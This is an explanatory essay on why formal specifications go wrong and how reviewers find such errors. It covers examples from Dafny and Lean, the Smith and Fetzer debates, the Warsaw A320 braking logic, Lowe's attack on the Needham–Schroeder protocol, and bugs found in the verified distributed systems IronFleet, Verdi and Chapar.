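# Human error in formal specifications: why correct specifications are hard to write and how reviewers try to catch mistakes

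## What a formal specification is, and why it cannot be proved right

A formal specification states what a program or system must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to process. Engineers write specifications so that a computer can check, by proof or exhaustive search, whether a program meets them. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing carried out such a proof by hand for a small program in 1948, and Robert Floyd published a general method in 1967. Researchers have since applied the idea to microprocessors, compilers and operating systems.

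The check compares the program with the specification. If the specification is wrong, a program can pass and still do something nobody wanted.

### Terms and tools

The *implementation* is the program, circuit or design that has to do the job. The *intent* is what the people responsible want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification error* is any difference between a specification and the intent behind it.

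The usual specification for a routine that computes something and stops is a pair of conditions. The *precondition* must hold before the routine runs, and the routine must make the *postcondition* true by the time it finishes. A division routine might have the precondition that the divisor is not zero. An *invariant* is a condition that must stay true throughout, for instance that the total in a bank's ledger equals the sum of its accounts. Many systems never finish, so engineers specify them with *temporal properties*, which concern the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets an answer" or "the signal stays red until the train has left the section". They write these properties in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two common versions are linear temporal logic (LTL) and signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities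 and time limits.

Three kinds of tool do the checking. A *model checker* takes a description of a system's states and the possible steps between them, searches the reachable states for a violation of the property, and prints the steps that lead to any violation it finds. A *program verifier* checks code. In Dafny, for example, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes preconditions and postconditions beside the code, and Dafny translates them and the code into logical formulas that it passes to Z3, an automatic solver. A *proof assistant* leaves more of the work to its user, who writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, has attracted more mathematicians than any other proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Programmers can also use Lean (2026), which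 has the same language for code and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step.

All of these tools take the specification as given. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line is the postcondition. It requires the output *b* to be in order, meaning that whenever position *i* comes before position *j*, the number at *i* is no larger than the number at *j*. The body of the routine ignores the input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order, so the postcondition holds and Dafny correctly accepts the program.

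The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. In Dafny that takes one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which makes the empty list fail. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, gives the full property as "a sorted permutation of its input", and leaves the routine's speed to testing. Whether this is enough depends on what the routine is for. Someone who sorts staff records by surname may need two people called Jones to stay in their original order, but the two-line postcondition, adapted to compare surnames, would let them change places.

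The first version is *too weak* because it allows behaviour that the intent forbids. A specification can also be *too strong* and forbid behaviour that the intent allows.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that an implementation meets its specification, while *validation* means checking that the specification expresses the intent. Dafny verified the empty-list routine, but nobody had validated its postcondition.

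In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) in *Communications of the ACM*, a developer with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software divided errors into mistakes in the implementation and mistakes in the specification. He could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful to him. This is one man's experience in one field, but it fits his division, because a proof can only deal with mistakes in the implementation.

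People who believe in verification make the same distinction. The seL4 operating system kernel is among the best-known verified programs, and its developers still test it. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) asked one of them, Gerwin Klein, what there was left to test. Klein's list includes unverified configurations, code that the proof assumes is correct, and timing. It also includes validation, in which the developers test the verified code itself to confirm that the interface is the one they intended.

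### The argument

One could hope to do validation by proof as well, and so be rid of the tests. There is a short argument that this is impossible:

1. A proof of correctness establishes a relation between two formal texts, such as a program and a specification.
2. Intent is not a formal text.
3. Therefore no proof connects a specification to the intent behind it.

The best-known defence of the first premise is *The Limits of Correctness*, which Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist then at Xerox and Stanford, wrote for a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war. Smith (1985) imagines a program for factoring numbers. The specification requires that, given a number C, the program produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then runs it on 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, and it will return 1 and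 C for every C, even though the proof is valid. The programmer then adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification.

Smith concluded that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. If they disagree, there is no general reason to trust the specification over the program, and in practice people adjust both until they agree. He wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency", and thought the word "correctness" was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He still saw some value in the proofs, because trying to construct one forces people to be explicit and often leads them to find mistakes.

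For the second premise, his best example is a contract for a refrigerator, which must be precise enough to guarantee that the customer will be happy with whatever the supplier delivers. The refrigerator should hold a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, draw no more than 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. It should also not weigh a ton or fling projectiles when someone opens the door, though nobody would think to write that down. The contract can also demand too much. If a customer puts a running toaster inside, the refrigerator will violate the temperature clause, but we would blame the customer. Ordinary contracts work because their readers share common sense. A proof can rely only on the parts of that common sense that someone has written out.

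There may also be no single intent to capture. Smith describes a chain in which the public wants peace, the president wants a strong defence, engineers want certain circuits, and a technician has to tell two volts from four on a wire. It isn't obvious whose wishes the technician's program has to meet.

Smith's opening case shows how serious this can be. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack because its radar was reflecting off the rising moon. Officers doubted the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because the designers had not accounted for the moon and would have left it out of the specification too.

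Smith also argued from complexity, but that part of the paper is dated, because verification in 1985 was limited to programs of a few hundred lines and no longer is. The argument about intent doesn't depend on size, and it applies even to the factoring program, which would fit on an index card.

### Could intent be a formal text after all?

The obvious objection to the second premise, that intent is unwritten, is that we could write the intent down formally and prove that the specification implies it.

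John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, distinguished two specifications for a program that controls landings at an airport. The first relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for example by requiring that it not clear an aircraft to land until the one ahead has landed and left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second is that the aircraft land safely, which is much closer to what people want. McCarthy noted that, given a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, one might prove that a program that meets the first specification also meets the second. The theory would have to cover whether the sensors work, whether messages get through, whether the pilots obey, and whether there are aircraft nearby that don't use the system.

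Specifying the outcome people want is worth doing, because an airport manager can judge "the aircraft land safely" but not a table of permitted messages. Refinement, a way of proving that a detailed description stays within a more abstract one, rests on the same idea. But a gap remains between the formal text and what people intend. Someone still has to check whether the formal definition of "land safely" expresses what people want, and whether the formal theory of pilots describes what pilots do. Adding another formal text above these would raise the same question about that text, so however many levels there are, no proof connects the top one to intent.

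The second premise looks weakest where the goal is to conform to an existing formal text. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates, and if both languages have formal definitions, the specification follows almost directly from them. But people wrote those definitions, and they may surprise a programmer. Similarly, pure mathematics involves no sensors or pilots, but a theorem can still be about the wrong thing. Naskrecki says in the 2026 lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* that proof assistants can check a proof but can't ensure that the formal theorem expresses what its author had in mind.

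I think the argument therefore holds, but it shows only that the last step is a human judgement, not how reliable that judgement is.

### Fetzer and his critics

Three years after Smith, the philosopher James Fetzer made a broader claim that caused much more controversy. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. He wrote that verification was "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. He was arguing against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that programming is an exact science and that deduction from a program's text can, in principle, reveal every consequence of running it. The University at Buffalo's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* quotes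 Hoare and lists more than a dozen published letters responding to Fetzer.

The angriest response to Fetzer's article came from ten verification researchers, who called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They mainly objected that nobody in the field had promised the absolute guarantee about physical hardware that Fetzer was attacking. They added that his reasoning would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised just that guarantee. He said he had never called verification useless, but objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

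Other critics addressed the argument itself. Barwise's 1989 survey of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports the reply of Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) that a physical logic gate is so close to its mathematical counterpart that the gap hardly matters, and that verification aims at accurate predictions, as physics does. Dobson and Randell faulted both sides. They thought that the verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had confused evidence that a program will run correctly with an explanation of why it does. Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019) refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible by using a specification logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets that specification, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step, but the specification has no practical use.

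Barwise viewed verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a mathematical model applies to the world only as far as the model fits it, and there is usually no way to prove the fit. Engineers accept this limit when they build bridges. McCarthy agreed, and Paulson, who had signed one of the 1989 letters, still holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. By then the remaining disagreement was mostly about how much the early enthusiasts had claimed.

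Fetzer worried about the gap between a program's text and the machine that runs it, which engineers can narrow with better models of chips and compilers. Smith worried about the gap between the specification and what people need from the system. Barwise, a defender of verification, shared Smith's concern. He thought models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, but models of users and surroundings were much worse. He also observed that people commonly introduce errors when they translate an English description into a formal one.

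### What can be proved about a specification

A specification is itself a formal text, so people can prove things about it, including whether it is *consistent*, meaning that some behaviour satisfies it. In Smith's factoring specification, with A and B different from 1, requiring positive whole numbers rules out the answer −1 and −14, but then no program can meet the specification when C is 7 or any other prime. A tool can find this contradiction, but it can't determine whether the programmer should exclude primes with a precondition or ask for a different answer when C is prime, because that depends on what the factors are for.

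People can also check a specification by deriving its consequences. The full sorting postcondition implies that the output is as long as the input, and that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The weak version implies neither, and a programmer who tried to prove the claim about length from it would discover the missing line. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* recommend this check, along with using the specification to prove an application correct, which tests whether the specification is strong enough.

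Finally, people can prove that two specifications are equivalent. For example, a second author might specify sorting by requiring that each neighbouring pair be in order and that every number occur as often in the output as in the input. This is equivalent to the two-line version, which is some evidence that both authors understood the task. McCarthy recommended redundant specifications for this reason. But if both authors misunderstood the task in the same way, the equivalence proof will still succeed.

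These proofs make specification errors easier to find. There may also be fewer errors to begin with, because a specification should be much shorter and simpler than the program that implements it, as Crocker (2019) argues in *Fetzer*. This argument does not measure how many errors specifications contain.

### Coding errors and faults in the checker

When a verified system misbehaves, the specification is only one possible cause. Suppose the sorting routine loses repeated numbers. If the full postcondition is in place, the code is wrong, and Dafny should reject it. If the programmer left out the line requiring the output to keep the same numbers as the input, the specification is wrong, and Dafny is correct to accept the program. If the line is there and Dafny still accepts the program, the checker has a bug.

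Lean had a fault of this last kind in July 2026, which came to light through a proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean detected no gaps in the proof, even though it was wrong.

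De Moura described the events in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "false", a contradiction from which any theorem would follow, and reported it. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug occurred because the kernel skipped part of its type check for certain nested data types, those whose definitions pass through other types.

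Lean's users can guard against this by also running a proof through an independently written kernel, which is unlikely to contain the same bug. Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, one of these independent kernels, as Paulson recounts in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* Nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and the proof exploited both.

Human readers did better. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post, says that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could find the cheat, and proposes a bet that within a year some false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. Other ways to mislead Lean's users have turned up since. In September a security firm published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The proof relied on a feature that requires readers to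 trust Lean's compiler as well, and this extra requirement showed up in the output of Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms.

None of this involved a mistake about what the Collatz conjecture means. The Lean team repaired one program, and anyone with an old proof can recheck it with the repaired version. McCarthy had anticipated this in 1989, noting that a verifier is a single program, so if many people use it, getting it right may be worth a great deal of human effort. Specification errors can't be fixed this way, because each new specification has its own intent behind it and somebody has to check it afresh.

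## The ways a specification can be wrong

Some specification errors are mistakes of expression, where the author writes something other than what people want. Others are mistakes about the world, where the text looks right but relies on a false belief about aircraft, valves or other people. A careful reader can find many mistakes of expression from the text alone, but usually needs to know about aircraft to notice a false belief about them.

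### Too weak, too strong and unsatisfiable

Take a routine that receives an input x and returns an output. Let I(x) be the set of outputs that the intent allows for x, and S(x) the set that the specification allows. If the two sets are the same for every input, there is no error. Otherwise the specification may be:

- *too weak* at x, if S(x) contains an output that is not in I(x);
- *too strong* at x, if I(x) contains an output that is not in S(x);
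- *unsatisfiable* at x, if S(x) is empty, so that no output will do.

Smith's factoring specification, with positive numbers and both factors different from 1, is unsatisfiable at every prime.

The sorting routine shows how the sets shrink as a programmer adds requirements. Suppose the input is [2,1,2], and consider only outputs of three numbers, each 1 or 2. Of the eight such lists, only [1,2,2] matches the intent.

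| Postcondition | Lists it allows | Compared with the intent |
|---|---|---|
| In order | [1,1,1], [1,1,2], [1,2,2], [2,2,2] | too weak |
| In order, same set of values as the input | [1,1,2], [1,2,2] | too weak |
| In order, same number of each value as the input | [1,2,2] | correct |
| Strictly increasing | none | unsatisfiable, so also too strong |

"Same set of values" is an easy mistake to make, because a set contains 2 whether 2 occurs once or twice in the input. The mistake has no effect when the input has no repeats, so a programmer who tests the postcondition only on such inputs will not find it. For [2,1], for example, the only ordered list of length two with the same set of values is [1,2], which is correct.

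A specification can be too weak and too strong at once. If a programmer types < instead of <= in the original postcondition, that line requires the output to be strictly increasing but doesn't fix its length. Among lists of up to three numbers, it allows four wrong outputs (the empty list, [1], [2] and [1,2]) and forbids the correct one, [1,2,2]. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list therefore still passes.

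The two errors differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. If a specification is too strong, the verifier may reject a correct program, which prompts the programmer to take a second look. If it is too weak, the verifier accepts the program and nobody has a reason to look again. Some specifications that are too strong also go unnoticed, because a program can meet them and still do its job. For example, a specification might require people with the same surname to stay in their original order. If nobody cares about that order, the rule only limits the choice of algorithm.

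Demanding too much in a precondition has the opposite effect and makes the specification too weak. When an input breaks the precondition, the routine may return anything, so S(x) contains every output. If the sorting routine's precondition forbids repeats in the input, all eight lists become acceptable for [2,1,2].

The same definitions apply to systems that never finish, with whole runs of the system in place of outputs.

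### Vacuity

In logic, an "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Suppose several computers share a printer, and an engineer wants to check the property "always, if a request arrives, a grant follows". The engineer builds a model of the printer's controller and its surroundings, but forgets the step in which a computer sends a request. No request can arrive in that model, so the condition is always false and the property holds. The model checker would report that the property holds even if the controller never granted anything. It would also confirm the property "always, if a request arrives, no grant ever follows".

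A property is *vacuous* in a model if it holds for a trivial reason, in this case because its condition never arises. The wording may be exactly what people want. The fault here is in the model, and the same property would be a real test of a model in which requests arrive. Code can have the same problem. If a programmer gives a routine the precondition that n is greater than 10 and less than 5, no input qualifies, and Dafny will accept a body that does nothing useful.

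Vacuity isn't always a mistake. A railway engineer may write "if two trains are in the same section, both brake" and hope the condition never arises. Tools can find many vacuous properties, but a person has to decide which matter.

### Omission and mistranslation

An *omission* is a requirement that nobody wrote down, like the missing line about keeping the same numbers. Each requirement in a postcondition can only remove outputs from S(x), so leaving one out can make the specification too weak but never too strong.

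A specification that leaves out an exception can require something its author never intended. In *The meaning of requirements*, the British software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) gives the example of a rule for a lift that is standing at a floor. When someone inside pushes the button for the doors, the doors must start opening within half a second. If the author forgot to say that the lift must be standing at a floor, the rule would require the doors to open between floors. Jackson warns that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, so no author can be sure of having listed them all.

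In a *mistranslation*, the author has the right requirement in mind but writes a formula that means something else. The error often involves quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is". "A guard responds to every alarm" can mean that for every alarm there is a guard who responds, or that there is one guard who responds to all of them. The formulas for these two readings differ only in the order of their quantifiers. A company whose two guards work alternate shifts satisfies the first reading but violates the second.

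Authors also make mistakes with implications. "Everyone with access to the laboratory has had training" should become "for every person, if that person has access, that person has had training". If the author writes "and" in place of "if ... then", the formula requires every person to have both access and training. An author may also write only one direction of a two-way condition. For example, a lamp may need to be lit exactly when a valve is shut. "If the valve is shut, the lamp is lit" is too weak, because a lamp that is always lit satisfies it.

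A formula can also have the right structure but a badly chosen term. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. According to Jackson, the indicator showed only whether the current was on in the electromagnet that worked the valve. He thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written an explicit *designation* for "valve shut", which is an informal rule for recognising what a formal term refers to.

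Such rules need careful wording. "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers count, and "natural mother" doesn't settle cases of surrogacy. In a system for an airline, Jackson prefers to designate take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably, rather than flights. He asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and whether two planes can fly the same shuttle flight at once. He would instead define a "trip" as a take-off together with the next landing by the same plane.

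Missing designations also make errors harder for reviewers to find. A reader who hasn't been told what a term means has to work it out from the statements that use it. If one of those statements looks false, the reader assumes he has misunderstood the term and reinterprets it until the statement is true. Jackson points out that such a reader cannot critically check whether the statements are true.

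In another of his examples, a warehouse's expected stock is defined as all recorded deliveries minus all recorded withdrawals. This is a definition, so it doesn't describe what is on the shelves. "The number of widgets in the warehouse equals the expected stock" is an assertion, and it becomes false as soon as somebody steals a widget. An author who defines "stock" itself this way has assumed, without writing it down, that nobody steals. Proofs about "stock" will then be valid for the ledger but possibly wrong about the warehouse.

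### How a specification depends on the world

A lift controller can switch a motor on and off, but its passengers want to reach their floor. Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a scheme to connect what a machine does with what people want, starting with a joint paper in 1992 and reaching its mature form, in Zave's account, in 1997. Software engineering courses teach it as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", the name in Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), *A reference model for requirements engineering*. It has three parts:

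- The *requirement* R is a condition that people want to be true in the world.
- The *environment assumptions* D are claims about what is true of the world whatever the machine does. (Jackson's 1997 paper calls them E.)
- The *specification* S describes what the machine must do at its boundary, in terms of signals it can read and switches it can set.

D and S together must entail R, which logicians write as D, S ⊢ R. Anyone who accepts D and S can then deduce R without knowing anything else about the world. If the deduction needs a further fact, that fact belongs in D. In McCarthy's airport example, S would be the rule for clearing aircraft, R would be safe landings, and D would include the theory of pilots.

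In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. These facts belong to D. Under S, the machine switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches, it will stop 3.75 inches too high. The program still meets S, and a proof that it does is still valid, but D is now false and R no longer holds.

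Some assumptions about the environment are safer than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* distinguishes natural laws from hypotheses that could turn out false, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50 degrees", and from expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. His running example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up. Engines also speed up when the air conditioner starts, so a driver who parks on a hill with the engine running and turns on the air conditioning could find the car rolling, even though the controller met its specification.

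### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, 1994).

Besides its wheel brakes, the aircraft had ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and thrust reversers on the engines. Both are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's computers released them only when certain signals indicated that it was on the ground. Once a pilot had selected them:

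- The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The wheel brakes had a different condition, which the Commission describes inconsistently. In its account of the landing, the brakes depend on a wheel speed of 72 knots. That condition plays no part in its technical description, where the brakes normally become available when the wheels on both sides exceed 0.8 of a computer-calculated reference speed.

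In the spoiler example, R would be that the spoilers extend when the aircraft has landed and stay closed in flight. S is the rule about shock absorbers and wheels. To deduce R from S, one has to assume that a landed aircraft satisfies one of the two conditions and an aircraft in flight satisfies neither.

At Warsaw the assumption about landed aircraft failed for nine seconds. Earlier pilots had reported windshear, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left shock absorber wasn't compressed enough to register until 1,525 metres, because the wings were still producing too much lift for the weight to settle on both legs. The spoilers would have removed much of that lift, but the computers wouldn't release them until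 the weight had settled or the wheels on both sides were turning fast enough. The spoilers were fully out two seconds after the left gear registered, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

Changing the rule to require only one compressed shock absorber would have made the assumption about landed aircraft safer, but an aircraft that touched one wheel and bounced could then have opened its spoilers in the air. "On the ground" is as hard to define as "flight", because a plane rolling on one leg has landed for some purposes but not for others.

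Specification error was only one of the accident's causes. The Commission put the crew's decisions first. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The Commission put second the design of the braking systems and a manual that gave too little information on how much a fast landing extends the stopping distance. Standing water and worn tyres also contributed. The Commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway. It had travelled 755 metres between the two touchdowns, but earlier braking would have started from a higher speed, so these figures don't prove that it would have stopped the aircraft in time.

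Still, the Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers worked as soon as their conditions held. It also found that the crew had no way to override the lock, and recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. Before the final findings, The Independent reported that investigators had identified a "previously unknown problem" in a mechanism used on many airliners, not only Airbus ones. The pilots' manual also described the logic with ambiguities and gaps, which Ladkin found with the help of a formal notation into which he translated the braking section in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*.

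### A protocol that assumed honest users

An authentication protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 had a formal analysis, whereas nobody claimed a mathematical proof about the Warsaw braking logic. The protocol's analysis relied on an assumption that later users could not safely make.

The protocol lets two people on a network, say Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which the owner needs to decrypt it. They also use *nonces*, random numbers that each person generates for a single run. Four of the protocol's seven messages fetch public keys from a server. If Alice and Bob already have these keys, three messages remain:

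1. Alice sends Bob a nonce Na and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends Alice Na and a nonce of his own, Nb, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends Nb back, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Alice sees Na again she concludes that Bob is replying. Only Alice can decrypt the second, so when Bob sees Nb again he concludes that Alice is there. *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* lists two properties the protocol should have: Alice sent the last message Bob receives, and nobody but Alice and Bob knows Nb.

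Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal system, known as BAN logic after their initials. Its formulas express claims such as "Bob believes X", "Alice once said X" and "X is fresh", meaning that nobody sent X before the current run. One rule lets Bob conclude that Alice believes X now if he believes that X is fresh and that Alice once said it. To analyse a protocol, Burrows and his colleagues rewrote each message as a formula for what it was meant to convey, listed what the participants believed at the start, and applied the rules.

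Burrows and colleagues found a weakness in the protocol. Alice and Bob had to assume that the server's messages containing the public keys were fresh, although an attacker might replay old ones. Burrows and colleagues suggested adding timestamps. Given the assumption of freshness, they derived the beliefs that the protocol was supposed to produce. Alice ends up believing that Bob regards Nb as a secret between the two of them, and Bob believes that Alice regards Na as one.

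They allowed for hostile outsiders, but wrote that they made no attempt to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", a principal being a participant in the protocol. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered a participant who cheats. Call him Ivan. He is an ordinary user of the network with keys of his own, and he can intercept messages, but he can't decrypt messages meant for others or guess their nonces. The attack begins when Alice chooses to open a session with him:

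1. Alice sends Ivan Na and her name, encrypted with Ivan's public key.
2. Ivan decrypts this, encrypts the contents again with Bob's public key, and sends them to Bob as if he were Alice.
3. Bob replies to Alice with Na and Nb, encrypted with her public key. Ivan intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. Ivan forwards it to Alice unchanged. It has the form she expects from Ivan, since it contains her Na.
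5. Alice decrypts it and returns Nb to Ivan, encrypted with Ivan's public key.
6. Ivan decrypts Nb and sends it to Bob, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Bob now believes that he has a session with Alice, who has never tried to contact him. Ivan also knows both nonces, which some designers had proposed using as proof of identity in later messages. Lowe noted that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can write to it as Alice and ask it to transfer £1,000 to his own account. Nobody has broken the encryption, and Alice and Bob have both followed the protocol.

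The BAN derivation fails here when it translates a message into a formula. Burrows and colleagues read Alice's last message as conveying that she regards Na as a secret she shares with Bob, reasoning that she wouldn't send it otherwise. But the message contains only Nb, with no names. In the attack, Alice sends Nb believing that she shares the secrets with Ivan, and Ivan passes it on, which an honest participant would not do. The rules of the logic were not at fault. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the domain assumptions D included the honesty of every participant, and the requirement R does not follow without it.

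Whether this counts as a specification error depends on who was relying on the protocol. The BAN analysis stated its exclusion near the beginning, so a reader who needed protection only from outsiders had no reason to complain. But on a network where strangers can register, users also need protection from one another. Nobody found the attack until 17 years after the protocol's publication, although Needham had helped to design and analyse the protocol.

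The repair is to add Bob's name to the second message. At step 4, Alice would then see Bob's name where she expected Ivan's, and stop. Lowe conjectured that this version was safe against all attacks that don't exploit the encryption method itself. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) used an automatic checker, FDR, to find the attack and then show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system. He also proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size.

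That result made its own assumption by treating encryption as an idealised operation. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) objected that all earlier proofs of the repaired protocol rested on "unfounded abstractions from cryptography". Their own proof also used an idealised model of encryption, but one that they could implement in a provably secure way.

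## Specification errors found in systems that had been proved correct

Lowe attacked a protocol whose analysts had always acknowledged what their analysis left out. Programs and protocols that people had declared proved correct have also turned out to have faults. Some of these faults lie in the specification, others in an assumption about the system's surroundings, and many in code that the proof never covered, though reports tend to call them all "bugs in verified software".

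### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a set of computers that cooperate over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for faults in three such systems, all research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, run copies of a service on several servers, so that the service survives when some servers crash and looks to clients like a single machine. IronFleet uses a published protocol called MultiPaxos to do this, and Verdi uses one called Raft. The third, Chapar, stores data on several servers with a weaker guarantee, roughly that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. IronFleet's developers used Dafny, and the other two teams used the proof assistant Coq.

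A verified server still has to read from a network and write to a disk. In all three systems, unverified code connects the proved part to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues call this code the *shim layer*.

They read the source code, specifications and documentation, and listed what each system seemed to take for granted. They then tested those assumptions with tools that disturbed the network and the disk, for example by duplicating packets or interrupting a write. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs, which the slides for Fonseca and colleagues' talk divide by where they lay:

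| Where the bug lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but a mistake in its unverified code erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm relied on a network that delivers each message exactly once, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite a new value with an old one, after which a client might see a reply but not the request that had prompted it. Chapar's developers correctly answered that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model requires.

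One of Verdi's crashes occurred in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function called itself repeatedly to list the entries a recovering server had missed, and it ran out of memory when the server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use.

The tool bugs resemble the Lean fault of 2026. IronFleet's distribution included a copy of the prover Z3 with incompatible libraries, so Z3 crashed at startup. The build program read Dafny's first message, which reported no errors, but not the second, which reported the crash, so it accepted any program, including one that asserted "false".

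### The missing guarantee in IronFleet

Suppose a counter on an IronFleet server is at 5 and a client asks the server to add 1. The reply gets lost, so the client sends the request again. If the server carries out both requests, the counter will end up at 7. IronFleet numbers each client's requests and ignores repeats so that each request is carried out only once, a guarantee known as *exactly-once semantics*.

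IronFleet's specification was too weak because it did not require the system to handle repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the implementation to switch off this handling, and the altered program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a counter and proved in Dafny that the combination allowed a single request to leave the counter in any state.

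The developers already knew that the specification lacked this guarantee, and they did not consider it a bug. They had promised *linearizability*, which means that each request appears to take effect at a single moment between the client's sending it and receiving the answer. As they understood the term, it does not rule out repeats. A program built on top of IronFleet could filter out repeats itself. In response, they added a comment to the source code that says what the specification leaves out.

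If the specification is judged against the developers' own intent, they are right that it contained no error. Fonseca and colleagues judged it by the expectations of programmers who build on such a library, who generally expect each request to count once. In a payment service, a request that counted twice would mean paying a bill twice. Fonseca and colleagues also admit that the gap was not obvious to them at first, even though they were looking for gaps in the specification.

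The other specification bug was a typo. In one of Chapar's example programs, a client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it is "Uploaded", fetches the photo and is supposed to check that it exists. The programmer had typed `post` instead of `photo`, so the program checked that the post was not empty. That check could never fail, because the program reached it only if the post was "Uploaded".

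Neither bug made a server give a wrong answer. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a verified component can violate a verified property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it. IronFleet's specification had a gap, but the code that the gap left unchecked was correct. The gap endangered later versions, because Dafny would not have warned a programmer who broke the handling of repeats.

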